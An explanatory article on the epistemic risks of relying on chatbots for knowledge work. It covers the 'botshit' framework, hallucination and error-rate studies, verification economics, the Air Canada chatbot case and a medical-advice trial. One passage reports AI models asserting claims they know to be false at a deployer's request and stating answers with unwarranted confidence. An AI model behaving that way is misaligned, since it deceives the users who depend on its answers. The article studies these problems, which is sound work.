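# Epistemic risks of delegating knowledge work to chatbots: ignorance, miscalibration, routinisation and black boxing

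## What it means to delegate knowledge work to a chatbot

Knowledge work is work whose product is information or judgement, such as a legal brief, a diagnosis or a market analysis. Many people now delegate parts of it to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that answer written requests in ordinary language. Delegation here means that the chatbot produces some of the work while the person stays responsible for the result. For example, a doctor who signs a referral letter that ChatGPT drafted has delegated the drafting but is still responsible for the letter.

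Delegating knowledge work to a chatbot brings an epistemic risk, which is the risk of ending up with false or unsupported beliefs, or of missing true ones, because of how the knowledge was produced. *Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024), an article in the management journal *Business Horizons*, names four forms this risk takes at work, each tied to a different way of using a chatbot: ignorance, miscalibration, routinisation and black boxing. The article argues from a description of how chatbots work and from earlier research on risk management and on bullshit, and it reports no experiment. Its conclusions therefore depend heavily on whether that description was right and still holds.

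### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, range from a single character to a whole word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Developers build such a model in stages, and false statements can enter at each one. They first collect a large amount of text, clean it and split it into tokens. Then they train the network to predict the next token, adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts wrongly. If the text is wrong, old or one-sided, the model's answers can be too. Gaps in the text also matter. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, summarises earlier findings that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely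 a model is to fabricate information about it. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and people consult chatbots about these fields because they lack expertise in them.

The next stages turn a text predictor into something that answers questions. In the process that Hannigan and colleagues describe, which OpenAI researchers published in 2022, people write example answers to about 12,000 prompts, a tiny share of what users might ask, and the network trains on these answers. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A score built from human preferences can favour an answer that only looks right to the person ranking it. Training of this general kind also tends to reward guessing over admitting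 ignorance.

Developers have since added automatic feedback, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code and scores the result. Fluent writing does not raise the score, but the method works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

Chatbots in 2026 also do more before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes training the model to produce a long chain of thought in which it can try different strategies and recognise its own mistakes before it responds. Many chatbots can also search the web. The program fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can use recent facts.

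Both additions remove some errors but can introduce others. A search can return a page that is wrong or out of date, and a chain of reasoning can get a detail wrong. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes an example that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in 2026. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken a running total of 14,526 up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August, which nobody could tell from the number alone.

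An error in a chatbot's answer can come from the user's question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) considers what happens when people who go to court without a lawyer describe their case in lay terms and get the law wrong. It argues that the most likely and most worrying outcome is that the chatbot accepts the mistaken premise and bases its answer on it.

### Lies, bullshit, hallucinations and botshit

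A hallucination is plausible chatbot output that is false, or that its sources do not support. Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it, and one example can keep them apart. Suppose that a consultant is writing a report for a client and has to name the professor who coined the term "open innovation". The right answer is Henry Chesbrough. (The question, and the wrong answer "Michael Porter", come from Hannigan and colleagues.)

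A consultant who knows that it was Chesbrough but writes "Porter" because the client admires Porter is lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead others away from it. A consultant who has no idea, and writes "Porter" because the name will impress, is bullshitting in the sense of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1986 essay *On Bullshit* made the word a technical term. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether the statement is true, so the consultant would still have been bullshitting if the guess had happened to be "Chesbrough".

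Suppose the consultant asks a chatbot, and it outputs "Porter". This wrong name is a hallucination, but it has done no harm yet. If the consultant pastes it into the report without checking it, it becomes botshit, which Hannigan and colleagues define as "LLM generated hallucinatory content that a human uncritically uses for a task" (LLM stands for large language model). A consultant who looks the name up and corrects it has not produced botshit.

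Botshit therefore requires both a chatbot that produces false text and a person who uses it. The article calls chatbot output "provisional knowledge", which has no effect until somebody applies it to a task, as its workplace examples show. In 2023 the accounting firm KPMG complained to the Australian Senate about a document in which text generated by Bard, then Google's chatbot, linked companies to scandals that had never happened. Those responsible admitted they had not verified the text. An hour of checking would have caught the error, and a better model would have made it less likely.

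The definition of botshit covers only bad results, but much of the risk lies in a way of working that often gives good ones. If the chatbot had output "Chesbrough", the consultant who pasted it in unread would not have produced botshit, even though the consultant would have been just as careless and the next answer may be wrong.

Hannigan and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why people pass such text on. People bullshit more when others expect them to have an opinion and when they don't expect to be challenged. Hannigan and colleagues suppose that the same pressures encourage botshit. The analogy is plausible, but they do not test it.

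The article also classifies botshit by its relation to the training data. Intrinsic botshit contradicts the data, while extrinsic botshit is content that the data can neither support nor refute, such as a confident account of a company's secret plans when the chatbot should have answered "I do not know". Ordinary users cannot inspect the training data, so for them the distinction depends in practice on whether any source they have access to could confirm or refute the claim.

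### The dispute over the word

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) want to call chatbot output "bullshit" rather than "hallucination". They argue that lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with how the world is. They think a language model has no such concern, because its designers built it to produce text that gives the impression of describing the world. They distinguish soft bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves trying to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They say ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and may be hard bullshit if one is willing to attribute intentions to the system, for instance because of how it was designed.

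They also had a practical aim. Metaphors shape what policymakers and the public expect of a technology, and Hicks told Times Higher Education that the new term might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy tool (*Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*).

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, thinks the label "bullshit" is wrong and does damage. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) points out that Frankfurt's complaint was a moral one, about people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for truth. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody calls that bullshit. A model that lacks understanding can still produce output that tracks the truth, just as a compass responds only to a magnetic field but still helps a walker find north. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare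 wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence.

The practical half of Routledge's case concerns universities. In a 2025 survey that Routledge cites, 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment. Routledge thinks that bans and detection software cannot succeed when use is that common, and that teaching students how the tools work and how to question the output reduces harm. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, the journal article behind the essay, argues that the rhetoric of bullshit undermines this kind of teaching. A blanket condemnation does not help a student tell a good answer from a bad one. Routledge would prefer names for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for a confident explanation with nothing behind it.

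Others keep the word "bullshit" but apply it more narrowly. In *Output first*, Wyatt takes up a proposal by the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan to judge the machine's output rather than its state of mind. Wyatt compares a case in which ChatGPT lists five philosophy articles that don't exist with one in which Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Both outputs are bullshit under the definition that Hicks and colleagues use. Wyatt proposes instead that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims, so the list is bullshit but the review isn't.

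Wyatt's version is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because its result can differ from one answer to another. The compass comparison is imperfect, though, because a compass needle swings visibly when it becomes erratic near the pole, whereas a language model gives no such warning when sparse training text makes it unreliable. Hicks and colleagues are right that fluency and assurance are not evidence that an answer is true.

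### What has changed since 2024, and how often chatbots are wrong now

Like the philosophers who speak of bullshit, Hannigan and colleagues assume that chatbots predict their responses without knowing what they mean. They go further and claim that language models "still only engage in memorization". Many people held this view at the time, when models' test results were poor. The article cites TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of 817 questions on which the best of four models answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people.

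The claim about memorisation no longer holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the September 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. The model could not have memorised solutions to those open problems, because nobody had written them. The claim about prediction still fairly describes the last step, in which the program picks one token after another, but it is no longer much help in judging how good the answer will be.

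It has also become harder to distinguish a chatbot's falsehoods from lies. According to the 2024 article, a chatbot cannot lie because it does not know the truth. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims "it knows to be false" when its deployer's instructions called for this and the harm seemed low. Two months earlier, Anthropic had found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, stated an answer confidently while being unsure. Some false answers now have a cause other than missing information, whatever "knows" means for a machine.

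How often chatbots err depends heavily on the question. In February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The three best answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. The questions were multiple-choice, so the options always included the right answer.

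Chatbots did much worse on open questions about elections. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare and other news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A later test of eight chatbots, before the American midterms in November, found errors in nearly 40% of election answers. In one example from UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, a Gemini model listed election day as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline was a week earlier.

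Error rates of 5% for single questions and 36% for whole answers are closer than they look. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer containing eight claims has a 34% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), though many such errors may be trivial. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows error rates for both claims and answers in real conversations. With GPT-5's reasoning version, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of answers contained a major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its immediate predecessor, but the company measured this on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes and warns against treating the results as everyday error rates.

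Two kinds of question remain hard for chatbots. One is about falsehoods already in circulation. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false news claims in January, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims that its fact-checkers had already written about.

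The other kind requires the model to recall an obscure fact from memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that the company's Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Some of the other 30% may be questions the model declined to answer rather than errors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

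Full Fact's test with the small-boats question most resembled ordinary use. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, its researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber reports that the answers were usually right, but that some changed from day to day, and that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the central problem was that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

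## The two questions behind the four risks

Because error rates vary this much, no single level of checking suits all knowledge work. Hannigan and colleagues suggest that users decide how much to check for each task by asking how much it matters that the answer is true and how easily they can verify it. Both questions come from risk management researchers, who advise managers to assess a risk's impact and how easily they could detect it.

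Accuracy is crucial when a mistake could ruin an investment or injure a patient, but matters little when mistakes are trivial or easy to reverse. Checking is easy when settled, accessible sources exist, as they do for the definition of a word, and hard when the user would have to gather and compare evidence at length, as in a study of competitors. Sometimes nobody can check an answer at the time. Hannigan and colleagues asked ChatGPT how chatbots would transform the accounting profession over the next ten years, and nobody can know whether the answer was right until the 2030s.

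### Four modes of chatbot work

Each combination of answers gives a mode of chatbot work, a way of using the chatbot that suits the task. Each mode has one main risk.

| Mode | How much does accuracy matter? | How easy is checking? | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Little | Hard | Brainstorming | Ignorance |
| Authenticated | Crucially | Hard | Investing in an unfamiliar industry | Miscalibration |
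| Automated | Crucially | Easy | Pre-approving bank loans | Routinisation |
| Autonomous | Little | Easy | Answering routine enquiries | Black boxing |

In augmented work, the chatbot supplies raw material. In the article's example, a user asks ChatGPT what airport security teams could learn from casinos, and it replies with points about real-time monitoring and crowd management. A manager would sift and rework such ideas before anything depended on them, so a false one does little harm. The risk is ignorance, which here means that users do not know what the chatbot can and cannot usefully produce.

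The example of authenticated work is a large investment in an industry about which little current information exists. The investor can't look up the answer, so they have to estimate how far to believe the chatbot's answer and adjust the investment as the facts become clearer. The risk here is miscalibration, which means trusting the chatbot more or less than its reliability warrants.

A bank that uses a chatbot to analyse loan applications is doing automated work. The bank has plenty of records to check the analysis against, but a trained banker still approves each loan because a large bad loan is expensive. The risk is routinisation, in which the banker's checking lapses or becomes a formality. In autonomous work, a chatbot answers routine customer enquiries without a person approving each answer, and passes complex enquiries to staff. The risk is black boxing, in which staff cannot see,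 or do not care to see, how the chatbot produces its answers.

Anyone who reads only the abstract can easily get these pairings wrong. The abstract lists the modes as authenticated, autonomous, automated and augmented, and the risks as ignorance, miscalibration, routinisation and black boxing. Matching the lists in order gives the right risk only for automated work. Hannigan and colleagues kept this order in the published version. Their slides give the correct pairings on one page, but the next page has the heading "Ignorance - automated". Mahony, a communications officer at Spicer's university, lists every risk except black boxing in a news item about the article.

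### Does each risk belong to its mode?

The argument depends on three assumptions, all open to doubt: users can place a task in one of the four modes, they will then work as the mode requires, and working this way makes one risk worse than the others.

Loan pre-approval shows why it is difficult to place a task in one mode. A banker can compare an applicant's stated income with payslips in minutes, but won't know for years whether the applicant will repay. Much knowledge work combines facts that are easy to check with judgements that are hard to check, so it often makes more sense to ask the two questions about each important claim than about the whole task. Hannigan and colleagues accept that the modes are not always clearly distinct.

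The modes also describe how people ought to work, whereas the risks depend on what they actually do. An analyst in a hurry may treat an investment question like a routine enquiry and use the answer without reading it. People can also check too much. In the survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 36.6% of respondents said they verified creative ideas, the kind of output that needs the least checking under the framework. Several described checking as a standing practice, and one said they usually trusted the chatbot but always checked its response. These self-reports may flatter the respondents, but they do not suggest that users first work out which mode they are in.

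The pairing of miscalibration with authenticated work is the most convincing of the four. If users can look up the answer, the result of the check matters more than their trust in the chatbot. If they can't, trust largely determines whether they act on the answer, and they get few chances to learn how often the chatbot is right.

Routinisation fits automated work less closely because it depends on repetition, which neither of the two questions measures. A banker who approves forty applications a day may stop reading them. An engineer who asks a chatbot for one conversion factor before ordering an expensive part also has a crucial question with an easily checked answer, but asks it only once, so no routine develops.

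Ignorance is harder to place. Being unaware of a chatbot's errors does little harm in augmented work, because accuracy hardly matters there by definition. But users can miss good ideas because they never ask for them or because they dismiss them as machine-made. The article's advice for this mode, to build chatbots into decision-making so that people consider their output, addresses this loss. But the article's definition of ignorance also covers harmful output, and a user who is unaware of that will do more damage when the stakes are high.

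The weakest pairing is black boxing with autonomous work, where people can easily check a chatbot's answers. They can do so without knowing how the chatbot works, just as a customer can add up a restaurant bill without knowing how the till works. Opacity should matter most when answers are hard to check, because then the sources and reasoning are the only evidence that an answer is right. On this view, black boxing belongs with authenticated work.

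An answer can be easy to check and still go unchecked. When a chatbot works autonomously, nobody reviews each answer, because the purpose is to save that labour. The organisation's main safeguard is therefore deciding which enquiries the chatbot may handle and when it must pass them to a person. To decide this well, the organisation has to know the chatbot's limits. For example, a shop that does not know its chatbot is using last year's returns policy has no reason to stop it from answering questions about returns.

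This reply makes the pairing reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because the danger now comes from a lack of review, which can occur in any mode. The shop also does not need to understand how the chatbot works internally. The answers are easy to check, so staff could find the outdated policy by testing a sample every week.

Hannigan and colleagues concede that "each type of risk could appear in all forms of chatbot work", and claim only that each is most acute in one mode. Supporting that claim would require measuring the same risk in all four modes, which the article does not do, so its pairings of risks with modes are best read as hypotheses. The two questions can still help a manager if some of the pairings turn out to be wrong. McCarthy, Hannigan and Spicer (2024) base their advice to readers of Harvard Business Review on these questions in *The Risks of Botshit*.

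### The missing likelihood

Engineers who study failures also ask how often each one is likely to happen. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the aerospace industry developed in the 1960s, they score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. Souza dos Santos and Cabral (2008), in *FMEA and PMBOK applied to project risk management*, describe this standard method and cite a 2004 article by Carbone and Tippett. Hannigan and colleagues cite the same article in support of both their questions but leave out likelihood.

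They don't explain why, but it may have seemed sensible to suspect every answer when even the best models did badly on tests of truthfulness. Error rates now differ too much to treat all answers alike. Questions about the day's news and about an election can be equally important and equally easy to check, which puts them in the same mode, but chatbots make far more errors about elections. Someone with an hour for checking should therefore spend it on the election answers.

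Timing also affects detection. Souza dos Santos and Cabral count a risk as detectable if people can foresee it early enough to act. By that standard, a consultant who spots a wrong name after the client has printed the report has detected it too late.

Adding a third score from 1 to 10 would not be a good fix. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls multiplying such scores "seriously flawed". The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. Very different failures can also get the same product. A frequent nuisance scoring 2 for severity, 10 for likelihood and 5 for detection gets 100, and so does a rare disaster scoring 10, 2 and 5. An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest recommends replacing the severity score with the cost of the failure in dollars, because multiplying a cost by a probability gives a meaningful result.

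### When checking pays

Probabilities and costs also give a simple rule for deciding when to check. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from using a wrong answer, and C the cost of checking. A person who uses the answer unchecked has an expected loss of p × L. A person who checks it pays C and still has an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L from errors that the check misses. Checking is the cheaper choice when

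C + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to **p × d × L > C**.

Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, and that a check costs $30 of somebody's time and finds 80% of the errors. If an error would cost $5,000, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80, so it is worth doing, but if an error would cost $500, it saves only $8. The check breaks even when an error would cost $1,875. If chatbots get a certain kind of $500 question wrong 36% of the time, however, the check saves an average of $144, although the question is no more important and no easier to check.

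Manufacturers have long used similar reasoning to decide whether to inspect incoming parts. They inspect if the defective share is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. A factory can estimate the defective share from its records, but a chatbot user rarely knows p, which can change from one question to the next.

The four risks distort different parts of the calculation. Miscalibration gives the user a wrong estimate of p. Ignorance of the subject lowers d because the user does not recognise errors when reading them. Routinisation also lowers d, because a banker who skims the applications still spends time on them but finds fewer errors. Black boxing can hide a change in p, for instance when a developer replaces the model behind a familiar chatbot.

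The framework's question about ease of checking covers both the chance that a check finds an error (d) and the cost of the check (C). Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure costs almost nothing but may find few errors, while an expert's review is expensive but may find most of them. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI programs that work in sequence, gives a way to choose between levels of checking. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the loss an error would cause, multiplied by the chance of an error and by the increase in the chance of finding it. Suppose the chance of an error is 2%, and an expert could find 95% of errors for $150, compared with 80% for a $30 check. If an error would cause a $5,000 loss, the expert's review would add $15 of value, which does not justify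 the extra $120. With a loss of $50,000, it would add $150, which is enough to justify the extra cost.

The study also distinguishes between errors that a step inherits from the previous one and errors that it introduces itself. Checking the inherited material removes only the inherited errors, so a researcher who verifies every source and then has a chatbot summarise them still needs to check the summary.

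Sometimes the best choice is not to use the chatbot's answer at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on stored information, adds this option and finds that an imperfect check is worthwhile only within a middle range of stakes. Suppose, in the example above, that a person could do the task without the chatbot for $200 and make no mistakes. Checking the chatbot's answer costs $33.20 on average, which covers the $30 check and a 1.6% chance of finding an error and redoing the work for $200. It also leaves a 0.4% chance of an undetected error. If an error would cause a loss below $2,075, using the answer unchecked is cheapest. Between $2,075 and $41,700, checking is cheapest. Above $41,700, the person should do the task by hand, because the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected errors exceeds $200. In practice, people also make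 mistakes, which raises the upper limit.

Hannigan and colleagues include no mode for work that people should do without chatbots. Doing without one may be the right choice for an investment decision when a lot is at stake and there is little to check the answer against.

The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Its condition for checking has the same form: the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the worker notices, times the value of a correction, must exceed the time and effort of checking. The value of a correction allows for the time needed to redo the work and the chance that it fails. But the worker makes the decision, and usually loses less from an error than the employer does.

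Huang and colleagues show that a more reliable AI can therefore leave an employer worse off. Suppose that an undetected error costs the employer $5,000 but costs the employee only the equivalent of $2,000 in trouble. With an error rate of 2%, a check is worth $32 to the employee, who spends $30 of effort on it. A new chatbot then lowers the error rate to 1.5%. The check is now worth only $24, so the employee stops checking, without having become lazy or overestimated the chatbot. The employer's expected loss from errors rises from $20 to $75 per task. This $55 increase exceeds the $30 saved on checking, even if the employer was paying for that time. The analysis assumes a perfectly rational worker, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that an employer cannot count on better chatbots alone to reduce the harm from errors.

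### An airline's routine answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, centred on the difference between one party's loss and another's. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduced rate after travel.

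Moffatt booked flights in both directions for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. The airline did not pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page.

For Air Canada this was a routine enquiry, the article's own example of autonomous work. Its staff could compare the answer with company policy, and a single mistake would cost the airline little. For Moffatt the answer was crucial, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. The answer was also easy to check, so from the customer's side this would be automated work. The mode therefore depends on whose interests one considers when answering the two questions.

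The checking rule suggests that the airline could have checked its chatbot's bereavement answer once, before any customer saw it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. With the 2% error rate and 80% detection rate from the earlier example, having an employee check one reply would be worth about $10, which is less than the $30 a check costs. But a chatbot that gives one customer the wrong policy may well give it to others. If 200 customers lost the same amount, the total would be about $130,000, and a single check beforehand would be worth about $2,080.

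The same $10 would have been reason enough for Moffatt to open the link, which takes a minute or two. The tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the web page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot. A check can be worth making even when the person who skips it is not legally at fault. Rivers also rejected the airline's defence, which was in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

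Moffatt had telephoned the airline on the day of the first booking and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. No evidence showed that the employee mentioned applying after travel. Moffatt had confirmed the size of the discount but not the rule for claiming it, which was where the error lay.

The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although the case is often described that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was using, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. The case is therefore good evidence of who may have to pay for a chatbot's mistake, but it provides none about how often language models make mistakes.

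### Harm without a wrong answer

Both the framework and the checking rule treat false answers as the source of harm, and both leave the user to decide when to check. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that the problem lies in the design of the system. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A user receives a finished, well-written answer and feels informed without weighing any evidence. The paper distinguishes this from trusting the wrong source, on the grounds that a language model has no internal means of forming, testing or revising beliefs and so is not the kind of source that could deserve trust.

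Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Epistemia "does not depend on error rates". They think the danger grows as chatbots improve, because people more easily confuse a persuasive answer with a justified one. The checking rule instead implies that people should check less as chatbots improve, and can welcome the time saved.

Their point about users is sound. A consultant who pastes in a correct name without reading it cannot defend it when the client asks where it came from. But the same is true of someone who copies from an encyclopaedia, and nobody can do without borrowed knowledge entirely. Their claim about the machines, made in December 2025, is that language models lack genuine reasoning and any ability to monitor their own errors. It fits the reasoning models of 2026 poorly, as does the 2024 article's claim about memorisation.

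The checking rule can accommodate the part of their argument that concerns users, which is that checking an answer can teach the user something even when the answer is right. If U is the value of that understanding, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L + U > C. U is close to zero for a delivery date, but for a diagnosis that a doctor must explain to a patient, it may be large enough to justify checking a chatbot that is almost never wrong.

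Other questions have no single right answer to check against. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a chatbot can settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. In 2023, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" from the chatbot hides this. Similarly, a manager who asks which applicant is the most "qualified" may get a confident answer without learning that it depends on whether the job calls more for productivity, leadership or getting on with colleagues.

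Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine harms that can follow, at three levels. Some affect how people think, as when they stop deliberating about what a term should mean. Others affect the output, as when the chatbot's criteria silently replace the user's. The rest affect society, as when many institutions adopt the same reading and alternatives disappear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a chatbot often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice leads to one of these harms. Like the 2024 article, their paper makes a conceptual argument with illustrative cases. It does not measure how common the harms are.

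Their account covers work that can't be classified using the two questions. A forecast about accounting can be checked against what happens, but no later event will settle what "qualified" should have meant, so nobody can estimate p for an answer that depends on its meaning. Asking a second chatbot doesn't help much, because agreement may only mean that both chose the same reading. It would be more useful for the chatbot to set out the possible readings and let the user choose.

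*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) examines both the answers of four chatbots and the behaviour of the people who evaluated them. DeepSeek tended to give long, dense answers with sources that were outdated, irrelevant or non-existent, and the evaluators sometimes confused or merged the criteria they were applying. The study concludes that some of the resulting failures arise from the chatbot and its user together. In the checking rule, d and C therefore depend on how the chatbot presents an answer as well as on who reads it. Twenty references take longer to check than three, so a developer who makes a chatbot cite fewer and better sources can make checking worthwhile for users who would otherwise skip it.

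## Ignorance: not knowing the tool, and not knowing the subject

Hannigan and colleagues describe ignorance of the chatbot. A lawyer who has never thought of asking a chatbot to look for contradictions between two contracts is ignorant in this sense, however much law they know. Ignorance of the subject is a different problem, in which somebody who knows no law can read a chatbot's legal advice repeatedly and still miss an error in it.

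### Ignorance and miscalibration

Ignorance of the tool and ignorance of the subject are separate problems, and people can also fail to notice that they have either one. All of these differ from miscalibration. An imaginary client who knows no law asks a chatbot whether they can end a lease early. They have read a good test in which the chatbot got one in ten such questions wrong, so they are 90% confident in its answer. Their confidence matches the chatbot's reliability, but they can't tell whether this particular answer is wrong. A solicitor who could spot the error in a minute, but assumes that chatbots are nearly always wrong about leases, knows the subject and is miscalibrated.

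Good calibration still helps the client decide when to pay for advice. If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a solicitor charges $200 and finds 95% of errors, a review is worth the money when a wrong answer would cost more than about $2,100 (200 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95)).

Clients who don't notice their own ignorance will get this calculation wrong. Suppose a mistake would cost $10,000 and reading the answer carefully takes $30 worth of time. A client who believes they would catch 80% of errors values their own check at $770 after costs, slightly more than the solicitor's $750. If they would really catch only 10%, their check is worth $70, and doing without the solicitor costs them $680 on average.

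Hannigan and colleagues call it ignorance when someone overlooks an accurate answer because a chatbot produced it, but this overlaps with miscalibration. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the person considered the answer at all. A manager who reads the chatbot's forecast and gives it too little weight is miscalibrated, while one who never opens it remains ignorant of what the chatbot can do.

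### Ten medical scenarios

Medicine is a good field for studying ignorance of the subject, since most patients know little about it and many now ask chatbots for advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's knowledge makes up for what its users don't know. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones and a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

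Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults living in the UK worked through one or two of these scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

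When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

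The conversations show where the right answers went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models' responses included a relevant condition 26 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when the models were given the whole scenario. Users' final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so more of the drop came after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion.

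The earlier loss came largely from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean said in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). These chatbots often failed to ask for missing details that a doctor would have asked about.

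Two people given the brain-bleed scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to wording, "terrible" in one message and "worst headache ever" in the other. But the transcripts also show that only the person correctly told to seek emergency care said the headache had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as evidence that chatbots respond inconsistently to similar messages. It is also an example of a layperson omitting a fact without knowing it mattered.

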